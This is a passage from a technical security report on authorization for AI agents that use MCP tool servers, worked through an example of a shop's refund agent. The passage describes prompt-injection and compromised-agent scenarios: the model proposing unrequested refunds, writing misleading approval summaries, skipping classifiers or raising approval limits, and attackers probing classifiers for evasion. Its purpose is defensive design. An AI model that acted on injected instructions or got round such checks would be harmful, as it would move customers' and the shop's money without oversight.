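The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that agents running on servers require HTTPS for these addresses, block private network ranges and apply the same rules to redirects. An attacker can also change what a domain name points to between the agent's check and its request. Operators can prevent this by reusing the result of the first lookup for the request, or they can send all such requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

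The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer identifier in an authorization server's metadata document to be identical to the one the agent used to build the document's address. If the agent fetches a document from `attacker.example` and finds `honest.example` as the issuer, it must discard the document. Otherwise an attacker could pair an honest issuer's name with their own token address, and the comparison in step 7 would succeed when it should fail.

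### Registering the agent

The authorization server uses the client ID to show the customer a program's name and to send the code only to that program's address. The shop runs both the agent and the authorization server, so it can register the agent in advance. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* gives this method priority wherever it is available. A desktop assistant that connects to thousands of tool servers needs another method. In the blog post *Client registration*, the protocol's maintainers call it impossible to register every client with every authorization server.

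MCP earlier handled unknown programs with dynamic registration, in which a program submits its details and immediately receives a client ID. The authorization server has no evidence that the details are true. An attacker could register a program as "Shop Support Agent" with a return address on the attacker's machine, and a customer who approved it would send the attacker an authorization code.

MCP now recommends a client ID metadata document instead. The client ID is a web address, such as `https://shop.example/agents/support.json`, and the document at that address lists the program's name and permitted return addresses. An attacker can copy the client ID, but the authorization server sends authorization codes only to addresses in the document, and the attacker cannot edit a file on the shop's domain. An authorization server that protects something valuable can also reject documents from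 domains it doesn't trust.

This does not protect programs that run on a user's own computer and receive the code at a `localhost` address. Any other program on the same machine can listen there and claim the genuine program's client ID, and the consent page will show the user the genuine name. The authorization server has to display the return address and should warn the user, but the warning helps only if the user understands it. Because the authorization server fetches documents from addresses that strangers supply, it is also exposed to the same internal-address attack as the agent. The underlying standard is still changing. Version 03 of the draft, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), was published in November, while MCP's July revision cites version 00.

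An agent that holds a client secret must store it under the identifier of the authorization server that issued it. If the courier's metadata names a new authorization server, the agent must not send it the old secret, since that could expose the secret to an attacker.

### Consent, PKCE and the issuer check

An attacker can exploit consent that a user gave earlier for something else. Suppose the shop's staff reach an outside accounting service through a tool server, which uses a single client ID there for everyone. A bookkeeper approves the connection once, and the accounting service stores a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker then registers a new client with the tool server and sends the bookkeeper a link. When she opens it, her browser sends the cookie, the accounting service skips its consent page, and the tool server sends its authorisation code to the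 attacker's return address, which lets the attacker use the accounts in her name.

This is a confused deputy attack on the tool server, which is the only party that can tell the new client from the old one. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance therefore requires such a server to show its own consent page for each client before forwarding the user to the outside service. The page must name the client, the permissions and the return address.

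Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) uses the random secret in step 5 to protect the code on its way back to the agent. The agent generates this secret, the verifier *v*, and sends only the challenge *c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*)) with the sign-in request. The authorization server stores *c* with the code. When a program later presents the code and a verifier, the server hashes the verifier and compares the result with *c*. Someone who copies the code from a browser log or a redirect does not have *v* and cannot feasibly calculate it from *c*. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires agents to refuse any authorization server whose metadata does not list PKCE support.

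PKCE does not help if the agent sends the secret to the attacker itself. In a mix-up attack, the attacker controls one of the authorization servers that the agent uses, here the courier's:

1. The customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent starts a sign-in with the courier's authorization server.
2. The attacker redirects her browser to the shop's genuine sign-in page, using the agent's client ID there and the agent's own PKCE challenge.
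3. She signs in, and the shop's authorization server sends a code to the agent's genuine return address.
4. The agent is expecting a code from the courier, so it sends this code and the verifier to the courier's token address.
5. The attacker redeems both at the shop's authorization server and receives a token in the customer's name.

Step 5 is easiest against a client that has no credential of its own, which is common for desktop programs. The refund agent could make this step harder by also authenticating with its workload credential.

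The issuer check stops the attack at step 4, because the response contains `login.shop.example` and the agent had recorded the courier as the expected issuer. This protection depends on the shop's authorization server, because the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their identifier in the response. If the identifier is missing, the agent must reject the response when the server's metadata says the server includes one. Otherwise, the agent proceeds and the attack still works. The maintainers expect to make the identifier compulsory in a later revision.

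### The resource parameter and the audience check

The attacker at the courier has a simpler option, which is to have the courier's tool server list the shop's genuine authorization server as its own. The customer signs in on the genuine page, and the agent receives a genuine token and sends it to the courier's server, since that is the server it is calling. If the token isn't restricted to a particular audience, the attacker can present it to the refunds server.

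The `resource` parameter and the audience check prevent this only when used together. The agent asks for a token for the courier's address, the authorization server writes that address into the audience field, and the refunds server rejects the token because the address is not its own. MCP requires agents to send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it, in which case the token may arrive without a useful audience. The refunds server must then reject the token or verify in another way that it is the intended recipient.

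The resource parameter does not stop the mix-up attack, because an attacker who forwards the customer's browser can rewrite the request and put the refunds server's address in it.

### Revisions from 2024 to 2026

The first Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, from November 2024, left authentication and authorisation out of the core protocol. The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1. At that stage, the tool server was responsible for signing users in and issuing tokens. Under this revision, registration was awkward if a server did not support dynamic registration, because developers had to write a client ID into their program or ask each user to type one in.

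The Model Context Protocol's June 2025 revision classified tool servers as resource servers and required clients to use the `resource` parameter, so that malicious servers could not obtain usable tokens. Servers had to check that each token was issued for them. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the revision, explained that a separate authorization server now handled sign-in, so tool servers no longer had to. A company could therefore use its existing sign-in system. The protocol's November 2025 revision recommended client metadata documents and made dynamic registration optional.

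In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated dynamic registration, which they will remove in a later version, and required clients to validate any issuer identifier that an authorization server returns. They also tied client credentials to the server that issued them. The *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) explains that mix-up attacks are more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers. An ordinary web application might use one or two sign-in services chosen by its developers, whereas an MCP client may need to use a new one whenever its user adds a tool.

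Programs adopt revisions slowly. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one. An operator therefore has to find out which revision its clients follow before relying on a check that a later revision introduced.

### Why authorisation is optional

A tool server can still conform to the July 2026 revision of MCP without any authorisation. For HTTP servers that do support authorisation, the OAuth flow is strongly recommended but not required.

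The agent starts a local server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output, a method called stdio. There is no HTTP response to carry a 401 status, and normally only the process that started the server can write to its input. Under the specification, stdio servers should therefore take credentials from their environment, typically from variables the operator sets at launch, instead of using the OAuth flow. If the refunds server ran this way, the operator might put the payment provider's key in such a variable.

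The arrangement assumes that the user trusts the server program and everything else that can read its environment. A local server runs with the same privileges as the agent, so a malicious one can read the user's files without a token. The security guidance requires any client with one-click installation to display the exact launch command and get the user's approval before running it, and it recommends running the server in a sandbox. If a local server uses HTTP instead of stdio, other programs on the machine can call it, so it should require a token or use a restricted local connection.

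There are good reasons to leave authorisation optional for remote servers. A server that searches public documentation has nothing to protect, and a compulsory sign-in would only obstruct its users. A company may already authenticate callers with mutual TLS on a private network. Authorisation is also a lot of work to implement, and according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, implementers spend most of their integration time on it.

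The main objection is that a server can conform to the standard and still be unsafe to expose. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a security vendor's article, argues that a remote server that requires no authentication is conformant, not misconfigured. It cites a count by Zhou and colleagues in which about 41% of live remote servers exposed tools without authentication. Such a server could issue refunds to any caller and still meet the standard.

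A stricter rule requiring authorisation for remote servers that change data or return private data would add little work, because those servers need it anyway. Operators of public servers could declare them open. The rule would give auditors and customers a requirement to hold operators to, but it would not ensure that servers perform the necessary checks. For example, the audience check is already compulsory for servers that support authorisation, but a developer can still forget to implement it.

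### The call to the payment provider

The refunds server has accepted the agent's token and now has to call the payment provider. The simplest approach to code is token passthrough, which means forwarding the same token. A careful provider rejects that token because its audience is the refunds server and its issuer is the shop's authorization server, which the provider may not trust.

The result is worse if the provider trusts the shop's issuer and never checks the audience. It then accepts the forwarded token, and it also accepts the same token sent directly by the agent or by a thief who found it in a log. A direct call bypasses every check in the refunds server, including the check that the customer owns the order. When the refunds server forwards the token, the provider's log may also attribute the call to the support agent. MCP forbids passthrough for these reasons and requires a separate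 token from the upstream service's own authorization server.

The refunds server can obtain a separate token through token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020. For a service inside the shop, such as the order database, one exchange is enough. The new token would keep customer 5531 as its subject, name the database as its audience and permit only `orders:read`.

The payment provider belongs to another company and issues its own tokens, so the refunds server needs an extra step. The IETF's design for this, identity and authorization chaining across domains, combines token exchange with the signed-grant method that Anthropic uses for model access:

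1. The refunds server sends the customer's token to the shop's authorization server, authenticates with its own workload credential, and asks for a grant addressed to the provider's authorization server.
2. The shop's authorization server checks that the customer's token was meant for the refunds server and that this server may request payments. It returns a signed grant that lasts one minute.
3. The refunds server presents the grant to the provider's authorization server, which trusts the shop's signing keys under an earlier agreement.
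4. The provider's authorization server issues its own access token, and the refunds server uses it to call the provider.

Decoded, the three tokens might look like this:

| Field | Agent to refunds server | Grant sent to the provider's authorization server | Refunds server to payment provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | `login.shop.example` | `login.shop.example` | `auth.pay.example` |
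| Subject (`sub`) | Customer 5531 | Shop's merchant account | Shop's merchant account |
| Client (`client_id`) | Support agent | Refunds server | Refunds server |
| Audience (`aud`) | Refunds server | Provider's authorization server | Payment provider |
| Scope (`scope`) | `refunds:create` | `payments:refund` | `payments:refund` |
| Lifetime | Five minutes | One minute | Five minutes |

A token exchange usually keeps the original user as the subject. In this example, the shop's authorization server substitutes the merchant account, because the money comes from that account and the provider does not need the shop's customer number. Each service accepts only the token in its own column, so the refunds server would reject a token stolen from the provider's logs. The refunds server also needs a valid customer token to get a grant, which ties its payment authority to a live customer request.

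That protection depends on the policy at the shop's authorization server. If that server grants whatever scope the refunds server requests, an attacker who takes over the refunds server could wait for one customer's token and exchange it for the right to make transfers. Chaining also requires an agreement between the two companies, and getting each new token takes two more network calls. If a provider accepts only its own API keys, the refunds server has to hold a key that can refund any payment, and its own checks have to prevent all misuse.

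MCP's optional Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension uses a similar chain for company staff. The employer's sign-in system confirms the employee's identity to the tool server's authorization server, so an administrator can decide which tools staff may use and employees do not have to approve each one.

### Transaction tokens

A refund may pass through several of the shop's own services before it reaches the provider. Suppose the refunds server sends an accepted request to a fraud checker, which passes it to a ledger and then to a payout program that calls the provider. If each service forwards the amount as ordinary data, any one of them can change it.

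A transaction token fixes the details at the start. The refunds server asks a dedicated token service for a short-lived signed token that describes this one refund, and each later service receives it with the request. Its main fields, under the names in the IETF's draft, could be:

```json
{
  "aud": "shop.example",
  "txn": "7f31",
  "sub": "customer-5531",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "req_wl": "spiffe://shop.example/payments/refunds-server",
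  "tctx": {
    "order": "8812",
    "amount": "240.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "destination": "original-card"
  }
}
```

The `tctx` field holds the details of the transaction, and `req_wl` identifies the program that asked for the token. If someone who controls the ledger changes the requested amount to £2,400, the payout program rejects the request because the amount differs from the signed £240. The customer's access token does not pass through these services, so they cannot leak it.

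A transaction token's audience is the whole trust domain, here the shop's internal systems, so the token would not be valid at the payment provider. It does not authenticate the service that presents it, so each service still needs its workload credential. It also preserves whatever the refunds server put into it, including errors. If the model misread the chat and proposed £420, and the refunds server accepted that amount, the token would carry the wrong figure unchanged to every later service.

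### What scopes leave undecided

A scope such as `refunds:create` doesn't limit which order is refunded or how much, and MCP's rules for scopes mainly limit how many kinds of action a token allows. When a customer only asks whether a refund has gone through, the agent can begin with `refunds:read`. If the model later proposes a refund, the refunds server replies with status 403 and names the missing scope, and the agent requests a new token with both scopes. A token stolen before that point cannot be used to move money. This works only if the operator specifies scopes carefully, because the agent requests every scope listed in the server's metadata if the 401 response names none.

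The shop could make scopes more specific by defining one for each order, or by using rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client request a structured permission such as "refund up to £240 on order 8812". Someone would then have to approve a new token for almost every refund, and the authorization server would need data on which orders exist and what customers paid, which the refunds server already has.

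The simpler solution is to check each request where the server carries it out. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists it as a common mistake to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient without any authorisation logic in the server. For the refunds server, the rule might be:

```text
allow if  order.customer = token.subject
     and  amount > 0
     and  amount + order.refunded <= order.paid
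     and  destination = order.original_card
     and  (amount <= 100 or a matching approval exists)
```

The subject comes from the verified token and everything about the order from the shop's own records. The model supplies only the order number, the amount and the destination, and the rule tests all three. The following requests carry the same valid token for customer 5531, who paid £240 for order 8812:

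| Request | Scope check | Policy check |
|---|---|---|
| £240 on order 8812 to the original card, with a matching approval | Passes | Allows |
| The same request without an approval | Passes | Refuses, because the amount is over £100 |
| £2,400 on order 8812 | Passes | Refuses, because she paid £240 |
| £60 on another customer's order | Passes | Refuses, because the order is not hers |
| £90 on order 8812 to a new card | Passes | Refuses, because the card did not pay for the order |
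| £240 on order 8812, after a full refund | Passes | Refuses, because nothing remains to refund |

The server has to check the remaining balance and reserve the refund in one operation. Otherwise it could approve two identical requests that arrive together against the same £240. If an injected instruction causes the model to propose a £90 refund that the customer never asked for, on her own order and to her own card, the request still meets every condition of the rule, and a better token would not prevent this.

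A gateway in front of the tool servers can enforce simpler rules. Since July 2026, requests over HTTP must include the method and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can refuse refund calls from the product-search agent without reading the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also allows tools to copy chosen parameters into headers, which could let the gateway limit the refund amount. Servers must reject requests whose headers and body disagree, because otherwise a caller could name a harmless tool in the header and the refund tool in the body. The gateway still cannot determine who owns order 8812 without consulting the shop's records.

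The same revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep state between calls now gives the model an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The refunds server might return `draft-771` for a refund that awaits approval. Another customer who learned or guessed that handle could ask the agent to change the draft's destination, and his own token would pass validation. The refunds server should therefore store the draft under the customer ID from the verified token, here 5531, and reject the handle if it arrives with anyone else's token.

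## Design requirements for classifiers and approval services

The refunds server pays out more than £100 only if a matching approval exists, so it must check that the approval is genuine and applies to this refund. It must make the same checks on the classifier's label. In the refund described at the start, the agent collected the label and the approval itself, then called the refunds server. If the server had trusted the agent's account of them, a faulty or compromised agent could have skipped the classifier or the approval service.

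### Authentication in both directions

A classifier needs to identify its callers because different callers need different rules. The shop might apply loose rules to its product-search agent and strict ones to its refund agent. If callers could choose the rules through a field in the request, an injected instruction could lead the refund agent to ask for the loose ones. The classifier should therefore identify callers by their certificates or signed requests.

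An open classifier also lets attackers practise evading it. Requiring a credential keeps outsiders from calling it directly, but a customer can still practise through the support chat, because the genuine agent forwards every attempt. To count attempts per customer, the classifier needs the customer's identity from a signed token. An account number is enough to identify the customer, and Kasselman and colleagues advise keeping personal information in tokens to a minimum.

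The refunds server needs evidence that a "routine" label came from the shop's classifier, is recent, and concerns the refund being requested. The word alone proves none of this, and if the refund tool accepts the label as an ordinary argument, the model can write "routine" itself.

Standards offer little help with classifiers. The AIMS draft treats them as ordinary endpoints and declares communication between endpoints out of scope, so it would not cover a refunds server's call to a classifier. Signed responses could prove where a label came from, but operators have to decide for themselves what each label means, how it identifies an action and when it expires. A shop that buys its classifier and its tool server from different vendors will probably have to write the code to connect them.

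Even a genuine verdict deserves limited trust, because the classifier can be wrong and reads text that an attacker may have written. The refunds server should let a verdict stop a refund or send it to a person, but a verdict of "routine" should not override any other condition in the server's own rule.

### Who asks the classifier

The agent can obtain a signed verdict from the classifier and send it to the refunds server, or the refunds server can query the classifier directly before paying the refund.

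| Question | Agent carries the verdict | Refunds server asks |
|---|---|---|
| What shows that the verdict is genuine? | The classifier's signature on the verdict | The classifier's certificate on the connection |
| What ties it to this refund? | A digest of the arguments inside the verdict | The server sent the arguments itself |
| What prevents reuse? | An expiry time and a single-use number | The server asks again for every refund |
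| What can the classifier examine? | Whatever the agent sends, including the chat | The arguments and the shop's records, but usually not the chat |
| What does the refunds server need? | The classifier's public key | A credential for the classifier and a network route to it |

For refunds, it is better by default for the tool server to query the classifier itself. The server can then check the exact refund it is about to make, and a compromised agent cannot skip the check. Sending the classifier's verdict with the request makes more sense when the tool server belongs to another company, which may have no access to the shop's classifier.

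Neither layout guarantees that the classifier receives the whole conversation. A classifier that looks for injected instructions needs the text that was sent to the model, and a compromised agent could leave out the incriminating part. The model gateway also handles that text, so the shop could have the gateway submit it for classification on the way to the model. The refunds server would still send its own query about the payment.

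### When no answer arrives

Suppose the classifier usually responds in a fifth of a second and the refunds server waits up to two seconds for the result. If the server pays the refund when that time runs out, an attacker can disable the check by flooding the classifier or sending it very long messages. If the server refuses, the same attacker can stop all refunds. Refusing a payment is normally less harmful, because the shop can still pay a refund late but may never recover one paid by mistake.

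The response to a classifier outage can vary with the action. A search of the public catalogue can go ahead without a verdict. A £60 refund could go to a member of staff, who decides instead of the classifier. If the approval service is also down, the refund should wait in a queue.

Wherever the shop sets the default, the refunds server has to enforce it, because a developer can easily write an agent that catches a timeout error and carries on. The server should also treat an unknown label, a malformed reply or a bad signature as no answer.

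A timeout can also occur after the refunds server has paid, if its reply never reaches the agent. The agent will probably try again with the same approval. The server should recognise the approval's single-use number and return the result of the first attempt, instead of paying twice or requiring staff to approve the refund again.

### Who may change the rules, and who may approve

The classifier and the approval service both have settings that matter more than any one decision. They include the £100 limit, the list of approvers and the score at which a refund counts as suspicious. If the refund agent's credential worked on the administration interface, an injected instruction could make the agent raise the limit to £10,000. Every later refund would then be checked against the wrong limit, even though the check itself was correctly authenticated.

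The agent's token should therefore allow it only to request decisions. The administration interface should have a different address and audience, accept connections only from a network the agent cannot reach, and require staff to sign in as individuals. Kasselman and colleagues require policy to be versioned and reviewable. If each verdict includes the version of the rules used to reach it, the refunds server can reject a verdict issued before the rules changed.

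Separation of duties means that no single person can both set up a payment and approve it. In a customer chat, the customer asks for the refund and a member of staff approves it. When staff ask the agent for a goodwill refund, the refunds server must refuse if the approver is also the person who made the request. It must compare people rather than accounts, because some staff have two accounts. The agent's own identity should never count as an approver, and anyone who can change the £100 limit should not also approve refunds above it.

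A shop may want two approvers for a very large refund, but OAuth has no settled way to express this. In *Multi Party Consents*, contributors to an OpenID working group discussed grants that several people must authorise but left the feature out of the first implementer's draft. The shop could instead require two separate approvals of the same refund and have the refunds server check that they come from different people.

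### Turning a click into a grant

The refunds server cannot verify a click on "approve" in the agent's own window. The AIMS draft requires the agent to bind that click to a grant from the authorization server. If a request needs a person's confirmation, the draft directs the authorization server to refuse the request or obtain the confirmation.

The draft recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, designed for approvals on a separate device. One of their examples is a shopper who uses a phone to authorise a payment at a till. For the refund, CIBA would work like this:

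1. The agent authenticates to the shop's authorization server and identifies the member of staff who should decide. It may add a short message and sign the whole request.
2. The authorization server validates the request and returns an identifier with a time limit, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
3. The authorization server contacts the member of staff on a phone, where they sign in and approve or refuse.
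4. The agent collects the result. Depending on how the shop registered it, the agent asks at intervals, waits for a notification before asking, or has the server deliver the result to it.
5. If the answer is yes, the agent receives an access token and the identifier stops working.

This flow never treats a lack of response as approval. The agent gets separate errors for a pending decision, a refusal and an expired request, and none of them comes with a token. If the server delivers results itself, it does not have to report that a request has expired, so the agent also needs its own deadline.

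CIBA also lets the agent authenticate the answer. To receive notifications, the agent includes a random secret in its request, and the authorization server must return that secret with the notification. When the server delivers the tokens directly, it also signs a statement containing the request's identifier and a hash of the access token, so the agent can detect a token that belongs to another request. Designers could protect classifier verdicts in the same two ways.

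An attacker could use CIBA to flood staff with prompts. Fernandez and colleagues therefore allow a user code, a secret that the person must supply before the authorization server will send a prompt. The client has to ask for the code each time and may not store it. Collecting the code in the agent's chat would expose it to the model, so the shop would need a separate form for entering it. The specification suggests exempting clients from the user code requirement if they already have a secure session with the user.

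The optional message in step 1 helps a person match what appears on two screens, and the specification recommends keeping it short. The message doesn't limit what the token can be used for, so a member of staff could read "Refund £240" and approve a token that allows any refund. CIBA also involves one user per request, so the token's subject would normally be the member of staff. The refunds server requires the subject to be the owner of the order, so the agent needs to present the customer's token with separate proof of the approval.

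Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that only the client can start a CIBA request, which fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task. For example, the refunds server may discover that the original card has expired and that the money would have to go elsewhere. A person should decide, but only the agent, as the client, can start the CIBA request, and it does not yet know about the problem.

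One workaround is for the server to refuse the call and explain what approval it needs. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an individual proposal, defines an error for this. The server can attach a structured description of the missing permission, which the agent can put directly into its next authorisation request. The agent still has to stop, obtain the approval and call the tool again. A malicious tool server could also describe a permission that benefits an attacker, so the authorization server should check the description before showing it to anyone.

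### Putting the amount in the request

The structured description is a rich authorization request, which can include the amount that a scope leaves out. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, have the client send it in a field called `authorization_details`, which holds one or more JSON objects. Each object has a type, and the type determines which other fields are allowed. For the refund, the shop could define this object:

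```json
{
  "type": "https://shop.example/refund",
  "locations": ["https://refunds.shop.example/mcp"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "order": "8812",
  "amount": "240.00",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "destination": "original-card"
}
```

For refunds above £100, which already need a person's approval, the agent can send this object in a CIBA request. The authorization server asks the member of staff to approve these details, returns the details they granted, and must make them available for the refunds server to enforce.

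Combining the two standards is risky if the shop's provider supports CIBA but not rich requests. An authorization server that supports rich requests must reject an object with an unknown type or field, but CIBA requires providers to ignore request parameters they don't recognise. The shop's provider could therefore drop the refund details, show a vague prompt and return an ordinary token. To prevent this, the refunds server should refuse any refund over £100 if the proof of approval does not contain those details.

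The standard also does not define how to compare two sets of details. If staff approved £240 and the agent asks for £200, whether the approval covers it depends on the shop's definition of the refund type. A client that uses the standard's common fields to list several actions and several data types in one object requests every combination of them. A client that wants only read access to contacts and write access to photos therefore has to send two objects. The shop should likewise use one object per refund, so that an amount approved for one order cannot be applied to another.

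### An approval for one refund

The proof of approval can be a small signed record, separate from the customer's token. No standard prescribes the format below. To satisfy the AIMS rule, the shop's authorization server signs the record after the approval service reports a logged-in staff member's decision.

| Field | Value | The refunds server refuses if |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `login.shop.example` | The signature does not verify with this issuer's key |
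| Audience | Refunds server | The record is addressed to another service |
| Approver | Staff member 17 | This person may not approve £240, or asked for the refund |
| Agent | `spiffe://shop.example/support/refund-agent` | A different program is calling |
| Tool | `create_refund` | The call is to another tool |
| Digest of the arguments | SHA-256 of the text below | The arguments received give a different digest |
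| Expiry | 14:06 | That time has passed |
| Single-use number | `ap-6c0e` | A different request has already used it |

Suppose the staff member approves the first line below, and someone then changes the amount, so that the refunds server receives the second:

```text
{"amount":"240.00","currency":"GBP","destination":"card-4471","order":"8812"}
{"amount":"2400.00","currency":"GBP","destination":"card-4471","order":"8812"}
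```

The server computes *d* = SHA-256(arguments) from the text it received and compares *d* with the digest in the approval. The extra zero produces an unrelated digest, so the check fails. An attacker cannot feasibly find another set of arguments with the approved digest, and cannot put a new digest into the approval without the signing key. The server must compute the digest itself from the arguments it will act on, because an attacker could copy the approved digest into a request with the changed amount.

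The server's ordinary rule would also block the £2,400 here, because the customer paid only £240. On a £3,000 order, the rule would allow £2,400, and the digest might be the only check that catches the change.

The comparison works only if both services hash the same bytes. The JSON numbers `240`, `240.0` and `2.4e2` are equal but produce three different digests. Two objects with the same fields in a different order also produce different digests. Any of these differences could cause a legitimate refund to fail. The shop therefore needs one canonical form, with fixed rules for field order, spacing, character encoding and amounts. Lodderstedt and colleagues require exact string comparison with no further normalisation, so their scheme also treats "240.0" and "240.00" as different amounts unless the type's definition excludes one of them.

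An attacker can also exploit a loose format to make two different requests look the same. For example, `{"amount":"240.00","amount":"2400.00"}` repeats a field, and some JSON parsers keep the first value while others keep the last. The approval service could show staff £240 while the refunds server pays £2,400, and a digest of the raw text would match in both places. Both services should reject repeated fields before they calculate anything.

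The digest must also cover values that could change later. The model proposed "original-card", which each service replaces with the card currently on record, here `card-4471`, before it calculates the digest. If someone alters the record after the approval, the digests no longer match. If staff approve the stored draft `draft-771`, the digest must cover its contents, since the handle stays the same when the contents change. The approval should also record default values, such as pounds if the tool assumes that currency when none is given.

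A digest is compact, but it supports only an exact match. If the shop wants to approve "up to £240", the approval has to contain the amount as a readable field. A digest also doesn't keep the arguments secret, because someone who obtained it could try likely order numbers and amounts until a combination matched. Transaction tokens can carry the approved details through the shop's internal services.

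### Payment rules and agent mandates

European payment law already ties an approval to the details of the payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. For remote payments, Article 5 requires the provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. Article 4 adds that the provider may accept the code only once and that the code must be impossible to forge.

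The regulation does not prescribe a technology. Its recitals mention digital signatures as one possible method, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's device need not compute the code. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used the same wording in *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

The refund approval is stricter, because it also fixes the order, the tool and the program making the call. The difference is clearest for batches of payments, where the regulation ties the code to the total amount and the list of payees. On that wording, someone could swap the amounts of a £10 payment and a £1,000 payment to two payees without invalidating the code. A digest of the complete list of refunds would detect the swap.

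Payments by agents raise the question of whether a person must approve each one. Under the new Payment Services Regulation that the EU is preparing, a payment can avoid strong authentication if it is classified as initiated by the merchant. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that an agent's purchase does not qualify under the text adopted in October by the Council of the EU, which represents member governments. A customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment, and typically gives permission to the agent instead of the merchant. A standing permission given directly to the merchant could still qualify. The text is not yet law because Parliament still has to vote on it (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

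The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supports advance permission. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay when no person is present. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked records: a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. The parties can use both as evidence in a dispute.

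In the advance version described in Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, the user signs an open mandate, which contains limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate with the matching private key. The parties that verify the payment receive both and check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one. The open mandate should expire as soon as the task allows.

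The shop could use this design for small refunds. Each morning a supervisor could sign a mandate for refunds of up to £150 each, only to original cards, with a daily limit of £2,000. The agent would sign each refund, and the refunds server would keep the running total. The supervisor would see one prompt a day instead of perhaps 40. But the agent's signature doesn't show that a person reviewed the refund, so an injected instruction could still produce unwanted refunds within those limits. A mandate suits payments where the shop can afford the worst-case loss, but unusual refunds need individual approval.

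EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes it as a way for the participants in a card payment to learn what the consumer authorised the agent to do.

### Tired, hurried and misled approvers

A signed approval proves that staff member 17 pressed a button, but they may not have read the screen. Someone who sees 200 similar prompts a day may well approve all of them, and a stronger signature wouldn't prevent that. The shop can reduce the number of prompts by requiring approval only for refunds above a set amount, but an attacker could then avoid approval by splitting a £240 refund into three of £80.

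The EU regulation deals with this problem in its exemption for small remote payments. A provider may skip strong authentication for payments of up to €30, but only while the total since the last authentication stays within €100 or the count stays within five. The shop could likewise require approval once a customer's unapproved refunds exceed £100 in total. The regulation also lets payers keep a list of trusted payees they can pay without further authentication, but requires strong authentication to change the list. A shop that exempts certain refunds from approval should protect its list of exemptions in the same way.

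Approval also takes time, and credentials can expire while the agent waits. The customer's token in the refund example lasts five minutes, so if staff take 20 minutes to respond, the agent needs a new one before it can use the approval. The approval's expiry should run from the decision rather than the request. The refunds server also has to apply its full rule again before it pays, because another refund may have gone through in the meantime. A 20-minute wait does little harm for a £240 refund, but if an agent has to stop a fraudulent order before the van leaves, the shop would do better to set limits in advance than to ask for approval each time.

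A misleading summary is harder to deal with. Suppose the model writes "Standard refund for a broken lamp, customer verified" above a request to pay a stranger's card. A member of staff who reads only the summary will approve the payment, and the digest won't catch the mistake because it only shows that the arguments haven't changed since approval. The approval service should build its screen from the canonical arguments it hashes and the shop's own records, and mark any text from the model as unverified. The EU regulation similarly requires providers to protect the integrity of the information shown to the payer. Lodderstedt and colleagues also require the authorization server to sanitise the details it receives, since an attacker could hide markup in them that alters the page.

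An accurate approval screen still cannot show whether the lamp was broken. If the customer lied, the order, amount and card are still correct, and every check passes. The staff member needs evidence from outside the request, such as a photograph or the customer's history of claims, and enough time to look at it.

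## Internet scans of model endpoints, gateways and tool servers

An internet scan starts from a list of addresses that may be running a certain program. Researchers usually take the list from a search engine such as Shodan, which contacts machines across the internet and indexes their replies. They then send their own requests to each address. Researchers mean different things by an "exposed" service, depending on how far those requests go:

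| What the researchers observe | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The address replies the way a known program does | Anyone can reach the program | Whether it asks for a credential |
| The service lists its models or tools without a credential | Anyone can find out what it offers | Whether it would run them for a stranger |
| The model answers a test prompt without a credential | Anyone can use the model at the operator's expense | Whether the machine holds anything else of value |
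| The service accepts a key printed in its manual | Anyone who has read the manual has that key's powers | Whether services that refuse this key have a strong one |

Most of the tool-server scans below would count the shop's refunds server as exposed if it listed `create_refund` to strangers, even if it required a token for every tool call, so that no stranger could get a refund from it.

### Model endpoints

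Most counts of open model endpoints concern Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. The largest comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by Censys, which scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne. The project recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, from about March to December 2025.

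The total of 175,108 includes every host that ever appeared, so far fewer were online at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. These persistent hosts matter more to an attacker who wants free computing power, because they are more likely to be online next week. If the researchers identified hosts by address, they also counted some machines more than once, because home internet connections change address from time to time.

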